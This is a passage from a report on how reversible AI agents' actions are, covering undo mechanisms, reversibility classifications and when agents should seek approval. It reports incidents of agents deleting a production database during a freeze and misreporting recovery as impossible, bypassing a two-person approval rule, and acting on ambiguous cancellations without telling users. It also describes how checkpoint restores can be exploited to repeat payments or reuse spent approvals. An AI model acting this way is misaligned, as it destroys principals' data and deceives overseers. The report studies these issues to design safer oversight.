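An action can meet one condition and fail the others. For example, a log may show a customer's old address, but the principal may have no right to edit customer records.

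A call takes the class of its most serious effect, and a call the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. A company can lower a class if it records a reason, such as a reliable backup. The software then has to confirm that the backup exists before the call runs, or the original class applies. No backup can lower the class of a disclosure. The classes describe what happens when a call works as requested, so they don't cover malfunctioning tools.

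*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1 instead of sorting actions into classes. A person lists the ways to undo each tool's effects and gives each a confidence weight, *w*. An exact inverse scores *w*, an irreversible effect scores 0, and a compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* represents something like a cancellation fee. A sequence of actions scores as low as its lowest-scoring step. If *w* is 0.9 and *loss* is 0.2, a compensating action scores 0.72, a figure no more precise than someone's judgement that the cancellation fee is a loss of 0.2.

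### Hard cases

When an agent publishes a post on a company's public account, the action is R4, even though the agent may delete the post ten minutes later. Deleting it restores the account without anyone else's help, but people may already have read the post, copied it or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi apply this class to any content deliberately sent to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

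A payment is harder to classify. If a supplier's terms allow cancellation within 24 hours for a $10 fee, the payment is R2 for those 24 hours. If the money comes back only when the recipient agrees to return it, the payment is R3 at best. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund command doesn't prove that all the consequences are bounded. For example, if a payment empties a customer's account and their rent payment bounces on Wednesday, a refund on Friday doesn't undo the bounced payment.

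An edit to a private file is R1 if the agent has saved the old version. If a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the saved version would return the file to its starting state but destroy the colleague's work, as it did in every such test that Waghmare and Sufi ran. This is the same mistake as comparing the sushi restaurant with its starting state. Undoing the edit should produce the file as it would be if the agent had never touched it, including the colleague's paragraph.

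Changing access rights can have effects that reversing the change doesn't undo. An administrator can revoke a right and grant it again with one call each, but someone who loses access for an afternoon may miss a deadline in that time. An agent might also revoke the right its principal needs to reverse the change, and then only another administrator can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi put access changes in R3 for all principals. Granting access by mistake can be worse than revoking it, because the person still knows what they read before the access was removed.

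When an agent reads a file that contains a password, the file stays the same, so the read would change nothing under Zhai and colleagues' definitions. They also treat the agent's context, the text the model works from, as something the software can always cut back. But if an outside company runs the model, that company has already received the password, and deleting it from the context doesn't bring it back. If the model runs on the principal's own machines, the read may be harmless until a later call sends the text elsewhere. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software can raise to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the principal has approved every destination.

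Whether an exposure is compensable also depends on the kind of secret. The principal can change an exposed password if nobody has used the password yet, but has no such remedy for an exposed medical record.

Closing a browser tab may lose nothing or an hour's writing. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text from a formatted-text editor. Their registry labels closing a tab R3, which is too strict for a page that saves each keystroke and possibly too lenient for one that saves nothing.

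### Why a tool's name doesn't settle its class

The same command can belong to different classes depending on the circumstances. Suppose an agent working for Nina, the developer from the billing team, deletes one named branch from a private server after recording where the branch pointed. The table classifies this deletion on the R0 to R4 scale, changing one circumstance at a time.

| What differs | Easier to undo | Harder to undo |
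|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The main branch contains all the branch's work (R1) | The branch holds the only copy of some work, and the server keeps no deleted data (R4) |
| Environment | The branch has unmerged work, but the server keeps deleted data for 30 days (R1) | The branch has unmerged work, and the server erases it at once (R4) |
| Time | Nina notices the mistake the next morning and restores the branch | Nina notices after the 30 days, when the work has gone |
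| Who is acting | Nina can recreate the branch herself (R1) | A contractor has to ask an administrator to recreate it (R3) |

Unlike the other circumstances, the time left to undo an action can change after the call. The software may correctly classify a deletion as R1 at noon on Monday, but that doesn't help if nobody checks the deletion until the recovery window has closed.

A rule based on the arguments also needs to be written carefully. A tool that accepts any database command can read a table or erase it, and even a command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend lowering a class only for narrow forms that someone has checked, not for every command without an obviously dangerous word. In their own review, an AI model recommended R0 for a browser tool that searches a page but did not account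 for an option that writes the results to a file.

Kang and colleagues handle some of this dependence by letting a person attach a condition to an inverse. The inverse then counts only if the system's current state meets the condition, though someone still has to know which conditions matter.

### How hard it is to label tools

Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They labelled 333 tools R0, meaning that the tools change nothing, and 115 tools R4. The R4 tools made up 57% of the 203 tools that change something.

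They compared these labels with the protocol's standard annotations. A developer can attach four hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside its own environment (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a developer omits a hint, it defaults to the riskier value. Software should not rely on hints from an untrusted server, because a developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

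None of the hints describes how to undo a call, so Waghmare and Sufi had to translate them. They counted read-only tools as R0 and other tools that reach outside as R4. Among the rest, they counted tools that only add things as R1 and destructive tools as R3. No combination of hints produces R2.

As another check, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. The table shows how often the hints and Sufi's ratings matched the registry.

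| Registry label | Tools | Hints gave the same class | Reviewer gave the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| All | 536 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

The hints differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, or about a quarter. Most of the tools on which they agreed only read data. For tools that change something, the hints matched the registry in 83 of 178 cases, or 47%. If a company required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would change the decision for 61 tools. Twenty of these would need approval under the registry but could run without it under the hints, including ten that their developers had marked as read-only and the registry lists as irreversible.

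The reviewer agreed with the registry on about half the tools and gave a higher class in 67 of the 73 disagreements. They agreed well at both ends of the scale but almost never on R1, where the reviewer raised 30 of 31 labels. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to let agents take restorable actions on their own, because the R1 label would determine which changes the agents may make.

Nobody has established the correct labels, so these figures don't measure accuracy. Sufi, one of the registry's two authors, approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI model proposed them. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, which made disagreement look more common than it would be across the registry. Weighting each class by its number of tools gives a match of about 74%, but that figure depends on the same ratings, so it doesn't measure accuracy either.

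Some of the disagreements arose from unstated assumptions about whether outsiders would observe a change and who could reverse it. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically emails the guests. Under Waghmare and Sufi's convention, reviewers ignore such incidental notifications and classify the call by whether someone can move the meeting back. A reviewer who counts the emails will choose a higher class, since a guest may already have cancelled a train booking. Two careful reviewers could keep disagreeing about such a tool until someone tells them which effects to count.

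The figures also don't show how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, compared with 21% of the tools in the registry. The two figures are compatible because agents may call reading and editing tools far more often than the rest. The registry also labels each tool by its broadest effect before considering a call's arguments, whereas Anthropic used its Claude model to classify individual calls. Claude had little context for each call, so the 0.8% is uncertain too.

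### Severity, authorisation and autonomy

Whether an action can be reversed does not determine how much harm it does. If an agent takes a hospital's booking system offline for an hour, staff may be able to restore every record, but patients will still have missed appointments. Anthropic had Claude score groups of tool calls for risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, although it only reads data. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although nobody can take back a reminder once people have read it.

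Krakovna and colleagues found a related problem with penalties based on reversibility. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the comparison state, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. They proposed measuring how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*x*; *y*), 0)

Here *x* is the current state, *b* is the comparison state, and the sum runs over every state *y* in the set *S*. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1.

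Suppose the states differ only in which vases are broken, and *R* is 1 for any state the agent can still reach. Breaking one vase makes half the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999. This is better than a penalty that is always 1, but the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is hardly higher than for breaking ten, and a valuable vase counts the same as a worthless one, so someone still has to judge severity separately.

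Some scales combine reversibility and consequence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve kinds of action this way, from reading data to creating other agents. A single ranking is convenient for a bank that has to approve many agents, but it can hide why an action ranks high. Moving funds ranks high because it is irreversible, so a better undo command would help. Creating sub-agents ranks even higher, but because it multiplies what an agent can do, which an undo command wouldn't address.

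Whether an action is authorised is separate from whether it can be reversed. An agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs, which is irreversible but is what the user wanted. An agent may have no authority to read a colleague's private messages, even though reading them changes nothing. Kang and colleagues state that their score measures neither overall safety nor whether the user authorised the action.

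Reversibility can affect what an agent may do when it is unsure. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The search displays one reservation but reports that two match. Zhao and colleagues hold that the agent may cancel only if it has established which reservation the user means, the user has settled the question, or it tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. Under this standard, an undo command is not enough, because a user who doesn't know about the mistake won't use it.

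Agents often skipped that last step. When Zhao and colleagues made the actions reversible for 13 agents, those that had held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted despite a report of a second matching record, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of those runs.

An agent's level of autonomy doesn't determine whether its actions are reversible. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, not of who authorises it. For example, a manager's signature doesn't make a payment refundable. This is compatible with Waghmare and Sufi's view that an action's class depends on the principal, because they are concerned with who can restore the prior state, not who approved the change.

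An agent's autonomy affects whether anyone reverses a mistake while that is still possible. If a mail service lets a sender cancel a message for 30 seconds, a person watching the agent may catch a mistake in time. If the agent runs overnight, the same message is irreversible in practice, because the 30 seconds will have passed before anyone reads the log.

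## How well undo works in software

Anyone who calls an action reversible assumes that some mechanism can restore the previous state. Software has several such mechanisms, but each restores only part of what an agent might change.

### Five recovery mechanisms

Suppose an agent updates the prices in an online shop and gets 200 of them wrong. The staff's options depend on what they set up beforehand and how soon they notice the errors.

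A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. If the shop copied its database at midnight, the staff can replace the live database with that copy. This restores the old prices but erases every order placed since midnight.

A version history records each change separately. The staff can look up the old price for each of the 200 changes and restore only those prices, which leaves the orders intact. This works only for data that the history covers, and only for as long as the shop keeps the history.

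A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The agent opens a transaction, makes its 200 changes, and then either commits them, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back, which discards them. A check that finds a price of zero before the commit can cancel the whole batch. After the commit, a rollback can't undo the changes. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with a tool for SQLite, a widely used small database. The tool committed each update before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command found no open transaction.

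With delayed execution, the software holds an action for a while before carrying it out. If the agent emails customers about the new prices, the mail system can keep the messages in a queue for ten minutes, and anyone who spots a mistake in that time can delete them. The delay only postpones the moment when an email becomes irreversible, and it makes every correct email ten minutes late.

A compensating action makes up for an effect that nobody can remove. If a customer has paid too much, the shop can refund the difference, but the original charge stays on the bank statement.

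Recovery often requires several of these methods. If the staff notice at noon, they might restore the prices from the version history, delete the emails still in the queue, and refund the customers who have already paid.

### Sagas and a failed booking

Compensation became a formal method in database research. A long-running transaction holds on to the data it uses, so shorter transactions that need the same data have to wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for any part that was completed.

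Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this method to groups of AI agents. They pair each transaction *T*ᵢ with a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ. If *T*ⱼ fails, the software runs the compensations for everything before it, in reverse order:

*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁

Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that needs five bookings. The table uses invented prices to show one attempt to make those bookings, in which the Cologne hotel turns out to be full.

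| Step | Booking | Price | Outcome | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Flight to Berlin | $700 | Booked | $100 |
| *T*₂ | Berlin hotel | $560 | Booked | None |
| *T*₃ | Train to Cologne | $60 | Booked | $15 |
| *T*₄ | Cologne hotel | – | No rooms | – |
| *T*₅ | Flight home | – | Not attempted | – |

When *T*₄ fails, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. The reverse order matters because later bookings depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. The traveller gets back $1,205 of the $1,320 spent.

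The rollback cancels the half-finished trip, but the traveller loses $115. Other people could also see the intermediate steps. If the airline showed the seat as taken for an hour, another passenger may have chosen a different flight. An ordinary database transaction would have hidden those steps until the commit. Chang and Geng give up that protection because keeping several independent services synchronized adds a lot of overhead and can leave agents blocked while they wait for each other.

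Cancelling everything is also wasteful if another hotel in Cologne has rooms. SagaLLM therefore records which bookings depend on which, so that it can replan only the affected part. It also stores confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the model, which may lose track of them in a long conversation. A saga depends on its compensations still being available when they are needed, and the deadline for free cancellation may have passed by then. Where the dependencies allow, it helps to leave the booking that is hardest to cancel until last.

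Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems, not on real bookings. In one, a driver called Pat has to collect friends from an airport before a wedding, and an accident at 1:00 triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 replanned by sending Pat to the airport at 1:00, although Pat had already arrived at 12:40 under the original plan. In another, Claude 3.7 responded to a delayed flight by scheduling the cook to leave the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade.

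SagaLLM avoids such mistakes by keeping a permanent log of completed actions and having separate agents check each new plan against the constraints. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, though they also report that OpenAI's o1 model found a workable schedule. The comparison is qualitative, and the models date from early 2025. It supports keeping a record of past actions outside the model, but doesn't show how often a cancellation would succeed with a real airline or hotel.

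### Undoing a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, give the job of undoing to a separate agent. Their system repairs faults in cloud services, where a bad repair can make an outage worse. One agent detects the fault and another diagnoses it, and neither can change anything. A mitigation agent attempts the repair, and an undo agent reverses attempts that fail. Each attempt goes as follows:

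1. The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may make changes.
3. It compares the severity of the fault with the severity at the start.
4. If the fault is no worse, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them one by one, starting with the most recent.

The severity of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁ × |*A*| + *w*₂ × |*V*| + *w*₃ × |*L*|

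Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. A total outage counts as infinitely severe.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the mitigation agent moves work off a faulty machine, and severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9. The changes stay, even though they made things worse at first. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15, and the mitigation agent can try something else.

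Chen and colleagues prove that a run of attempts can't leave the system worse than the original fault, because no attempt can end with a higher severity than it started with. The proof depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly. To make that more likely, their software refuses any action that has no matching undo and replaces some destructive commands with recoverable ones. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, the software moves it to a backup volume. They acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult when an application keeps its own internal state or deals with outside systems.

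The guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between attempts. Customers are using the service during the attempt and may notice when severity reaches 30. The test in step 3 detects only damage that raises the severity score, so if a repair deleted old customer records without setting off an alert, the changes would stay.

STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, with each of three models. Chen and colleagues credit much of this improvement to undoing and retrying. An agent that can back out of a bad repair can risk trying more repairs, so undo made this agent more useful as well as safer.

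### Working out the undo in advance

STRATUS reverses what its agents have already done, while POLAR, the system from the previous section that scores reversibility, looks for a way to undo a call before letting it run. POLAR reconstructs the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls. It then works backwards through the proposed calls, looking up how to undo each one in a human-written list. This produces a proposed recovery sequence with a score. In the main tests, POLAR refused any change that had no complete sequence or scored below 0.80.

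Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six models and up to 150 runs for each combination of model and company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

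POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because these have effects outside the shop's system. This likely explains the retail losses, since many customers contact a shop to return goods. A rule that blocks every action that can't be undone will block some of the work that the principal wants done.

It is also unclear whether the recovery sequences helped. In one variant of the airline test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR count only exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so this variant blocked nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The weaker models may have benefited just from making fewer changes. POLAR also never carried out its recovery sequences, so the tests don't show whether they would have worked. The sequences may still help an overseer, who can read how the system proposes to recover before agreeing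 to the action.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, work out how undoable a tool is from the kinds of effect its code can have. L3M is a system from Amazon for running agents. A tool in L3M can reach the outside world only through declared kinds of effect, such as reading files, writing files or fetching web pages. Each kind has an undo ceiling, which is one of four levels:

- **Read-only:** the effect changes nothing.
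- **Reversible:** L3M can restore what was there before.
- **Agent-reversible:** L3M can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the change.
- **Irreversible:** L3M can't restore the earlier state.

In L3M, a tool's ceiling is the most undoable it can be labeled. The tool's least undoable effect sets this ceiling, so a tool that reads files and also runs arbitrary commands counts as irreversible. A developer can label a tool as less undoable than its ceiling, but L3M will not start if the label claims more. This avoids the problem of developers wrongly marking tools as harmless. People still have to declare the ceiling for each kind of effect, and a mistake there would affect every tool with that effect.

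L3M lets an agent use "tame" tools without review. These include tools whose effects can be undone and tools whose reach a person has limited in advance, as a grant of authority does. For example, an agent with permission to send code to one named server can do so without asking, although nobody can recall the code afterwards.

Undo is simple for files. Before a tool writes to a file, L3M saves the old contents in Git. Rewinding the agent to an earlier turn restores every file it has changed since. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a restored file matches the original, provided Git returns the same data it was given. The saved contents last only until Git's routine clean-up removes them.

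Eisenach and colleagues measured what an AI agent loses when it works without irreversible, unlimited tools. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks.

| Set-up | Tasks solved in three attempts |
|---|---|
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% |
| L3M with a general command line, no review | 41.7% |
| Claude Code with permission checks switched off | 59.5% |

Removing the command line from L3M reduced successes by about a third. The gap to Claude Code is larger, partly because L3M has had little tuning. The agents didn't have to recover from mistakes in this test, so it measures how much restricting them to safer tools reduces success, but not how much the restriction helps.

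### Undoing a change after someone else has worked

Most of these systems assume that nobody else changes the same data between the mistake and the undo. STRATUS enforces this among its own agents with a lock, but an office can't keep a shared document locked for hours in case an agent has made a mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The simplest overwrites the current file with a copy saved before the edit. A more cautious method does this only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy with the agent's version to find what the agent changed, and the agent's version with the current file to find what others have changed since. It then removes the agent's changes and keeps the others' changes, unless the two overlap.

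| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left as it is | File left as it is |

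Each result was the same for all four files tested. The merge preserved the colleague's work when the edits were separate, and otherwise left the decision to a person. But a merge doesn't account for meaning. If the colleague's new paragraph repeats a wrong figure from the agent's edit, the merge will remove the agent's sentence but leave the wrong figure in the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested a fourth situation, in which the software failed to save a copy before the edit. The software then treated the edit as irreversible and held it back. This is a sensible default, because a missing backup is much easier to deal with before the change than after.

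#### Git

In Git, a commit is a saved set of changes, and a "soft reset" moves the branch back to an earlier commit without changing the files. Waghmare and Sufi found that, in an ordinary case, a soft reset undid the agent's commit exactly, apart from some internal records they didn't count.

The soft reset failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps a record of what is being combined. The commit deleted this record, and the soft reset restored the branch and the files but not the record. The files look right to someone checking them, but if they commit again, Git will save an ordinary change without marking that it includes the other branch's work.

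Undo failed in a different way when a colleague committed after the agent. The command to step back one commit would have worked when the agent finished, but now it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this by postponing the undo.

#### Databases

When an agent creates a database table by mistake, the obvious remedy is to delete it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on SQLite, this worked for a plain table. Deleting a table that numbered its rows automatically left behind an empty internal table, which is harmless for most purposes but means the database was not restored exactly.

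The result was worse when someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, because deleting the table destroyed that row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that checked only for that match would have passed. A test of an undo therefore needs to check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

A more careful method worked for changes to existing rows. The software saved the old value before the agent changed it. To undo the change, it wrote the old value back only if the row still held what the agent had written. This restored the row even when someone had since changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the undo did nothing and the newer value stayed in place.

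#### Browser drafts

The results for closed tabs in the previous section come from a larger set of tests by Waghmare and Sufi. They also varied how the page stored the draft and how the user tried to get it back.

| How the page kept the draft | Closed tab reopened in Chromium or Firefox | Closed tab reopened in Safari | Address opened afresh in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Whole draft | Nothing | Nothing |
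| Saved for the current session | Whole draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Saved on the computer at every change | Whole draft | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| Saved on the computer once, after the first edit | Whole draft | First edit only | First edit only |
| Formatted-text editor, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox lost the plain text box's contents too, even though reopening the tab had recovered them. After a restart, the whole draft came back only if the page had saved every change and the user opened the same browser profile. The browsers were run in different ways during the tests, so their design may not explain all the differences in the results. An agent that closes a tab usually can't see how the page stores its text, so it can't tell which row of the table applies.

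All these experiments used small, constructed examples in which changes happened one at a time. They don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use, or what happens when someone saves a file during an undo. But a single failure disproves a claim that an undo always works, and these failures occurred with common tools in ordinary situations.

### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Many agent systems can save a checkpoint, a record of the agent's conversation and working state. If the agent crashes or goes wrong, the software restores the checkpoint and lets the agent try again. This doesn't undo changes the agent made to outside systems, such as a bank or mail server, so the effects of actions it took after the checkpoint remain, but the restored agent has no memory of them.

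Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how this can lead to a double payment:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the money.
3. The agent asks Bob's service for a receipt. The reply is malformed, and the agent crashes.
4. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment.
5. The agent sends $500 again, with a new reference number.

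The bank would have recognised the retry if it had reused the first reference number. A conventional program stores the number and resends the same request, but a language model writes the request again and may produce a different number. The bank then treats the retry as a separate payment. Bob could cause the crash on purpose, and repeat it for another $500.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code's built-in checkpoints, the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that were restored from a checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The test used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where it would do the most harm, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in everyday use. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related faults, including repeated emails and charges, in 12 widely used agent systems.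 None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use code and uses it to delete the data. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, when it still had the code, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, reusing the code worked both times when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used codes.

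The remedy is to keep a record of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint, where a restore can't erase it. Zheng and colleagues propose software between the agent and its tools that logs each such action. After a restore, a second model compares every new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the earlier reply and the action isn't repeated. If the call differs in substance, such as in the amount or the recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. The software also warns the agent before it tries to reuse a spent approval.

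Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this system, and the second model could misjudge whether two calls mean the same thing. For example, a user may want to send Bob $500 twice. Where possible, it seems safer for ordinary software to create the reference number and store it outside the checkpoint, so that a retry carries the same number whatever the model writes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this work with a formal specification of what should happen when an agent resumes, tests of five agent systems against it, and a repair to the component that saves checkpoints.

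Even a good log can't always show whether an action succeeded. Eisenach and colleagues point out that acting on the world and recording the result are separate operations. If an agent is making a payment and the power fails between the two, the log shows that the agent meant to pay but not whether the payment went through, so somebody has to ask the bank.

### When an agent deletes production data

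In July 2025, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live database that a company's customers depend on. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent then reported that it had deleted the database without permission, during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of the deletion only afterwards.

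The founder, Jason Lemkin, wrote at the time that the agent had also told him recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive said the company kept backups for such cases and announced that it would separate development databases from production ones.

The agent had enough access to delete the live data, but the backups needed to restore it survived. If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable, he might have given up on it. An agent is guessing about what it can undo unless it has checked, so the overseer needs to be able to inspect the backups directly.

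Wang and colleagues describe another incident from 2025, in which Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes. It took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, and restoring the service didn't undo the disruption to customers during that time.

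A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it too. If one credential controls both the database and its backups, a single mistaken command may remove both. Backups should therefore be kept under a separate account that the agent can't access. They also have to be recent, since restoring a midnight copy at three in the afternoon loses fifteen hours of work. Someone should practise the recovery in advance by restoring a copy to a spare server, checking that the data is complete and timing the process.

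## Whether reversible actions can be left to the agent

Many proposals for supervising agents divide the work by reversibility. The agent takes reversible actions alone and asks a person before taking irreversible ones. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Someone can undo a mistake in a reversible action.
2. Undoing the occasional mistake costs less than reviewing every action in advance.
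3. The software can tell whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it.

If all three hold, reviewing reversible actions in advance is a waste of the overseer's time.

### Who makes the argument

*A2H* (2026) is a protocol for contact between agents and people. It marks calls with irreversible side effects, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, as requiring approval. Agents also contact a person when they are stuck or unsure of the next step.

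Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose a stricter gate for agents that use a command line. They worry about commands that destroy data immediately, without the confirmation boxes a graphical program would show.

| Kind of command | When it runs |
|---|---|
| Read | Always |
| Recoverable | If the agent's confidence exceeds a threshold |
| Destructive | If the agent's confidence exceeds a much higher threshold and a person approves |

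The 2026 Singapore Consensus takes a more cautious view. Its companion report on agents recommends that humans make decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk and sensitivity as well as its reversibility. It would relax these requirements for agents that prove reliable. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) likewise classifies actions by their reversibility and the damage a mistake would do.

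The best argument for requiring approval only for irreversible actions is that the agent would rarely have to ask. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent making 4,000 calls would ask about 32 of them. If each took 30 seconds to review, the overseer would spend 16 minutes on them, compared with more than 33 hours reviewing every call.

The case also needs a strict definition of "reversible". Waghmare and Sufi hold that an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an agent act by itself. They require a tested way to undo the action and protection for other people's later work, in addition to the conditions for exact restoration.

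This definition makes the first premise almost trivially true but the third harder to satisfy. Software can confirm that a backup exists before an agent changes a price, but it can't rule out that a customer will see the wrong price before someone corrects it.

### A rule for when to ask

The second premise compares two costs, so a simple calculation can test it. Suppose an agent is considering an action, and let:

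- *p* be the chance that the action is wrong;
- *q* be the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches;
- *d* be the chance that someone notices a wrong action in time to undo it;
- *C* be the cost of undoing it;
- *L* be the loss if nobody undoes it;
- *H* be the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

A wrong action costs *dC* + (1 − *d*)*L* on average. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is *p* times that amount. If it asks first, the reviewer stops a share *q* of the wrong actions, so the expected cost is:

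*H* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × (*dC* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

*p* × *q* × (*dC* + (1 − *d*)*L*) > *H*

The left side is the expected saving from asking. Suppose 1% of actions are wrong, a reviewer catches half of them, undoing a mistake costs $20, failing to undo it costs $20,000, and asking costs $1.

| Chance of noticing in time (*d*) | Average cost of a wrong action | Expected saving from asking | Worth $1? |
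|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $100 | Yes |
| 0.9 | $2,018 | $10.09 | Yes |
| 0.99 | $219.80 | $1.10 | Barely |
| 0.999 | $39.98 | $0.20 | No |

With these figures, the agent should act alone only if someone would notice more than about 99.1% of its mistakes in time. If one mistake in 50 goes unnoticed, the agent should not act alone, even if undoing its actions is easy and reliable.

A company would find it hard to show that it meets such a standard. Among 100 known past mistakes, a miss rate of 1% predicts one miss and a rate of 0.1% predicts none, so the company could hardly tell from its record which rate it has. Worse, the record omits the mistakes that nobody noticed. The company could plant harmless errors and count how many its staff find, but those may be easier to spot than real ones.

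The rule also doesn't support asking before every irreversible action. When *d* is 0, asking is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds $200. A badly worded meeting reminder, for example, rarely does that much harm. A fixed requirement to ask still gives some protection against underestimating the loss.

The chance of a mistake also varies. Suppose a user asks an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" and the company employs two Sarahs. If the agent guesses, it has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one, but the user almost certainly knows which is right. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 1, asking saves about $20 even when *d* is 0.999. Here the missing information matters more than whether payroll can reverse the payment.

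The calculation depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- The principal cares only about average cost and can put a dollar value on every loss.
- The reviewer never rejects a correct action.
- Mistakes that get past the reviewer are as easy to notice later as any others.
- An undo always works once someone starts it.
- A mistake does no harm before someone undoes it.
- Mistakes don't make each other worse.

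Relaxing even one assumption can change the answer. The file, database and browser tests in the previous section showed that undo sometimes fails. If undo works 95% of the time, the expected saving in the last row of the table rises from $0.20 to $5.19, and the agent should ask.

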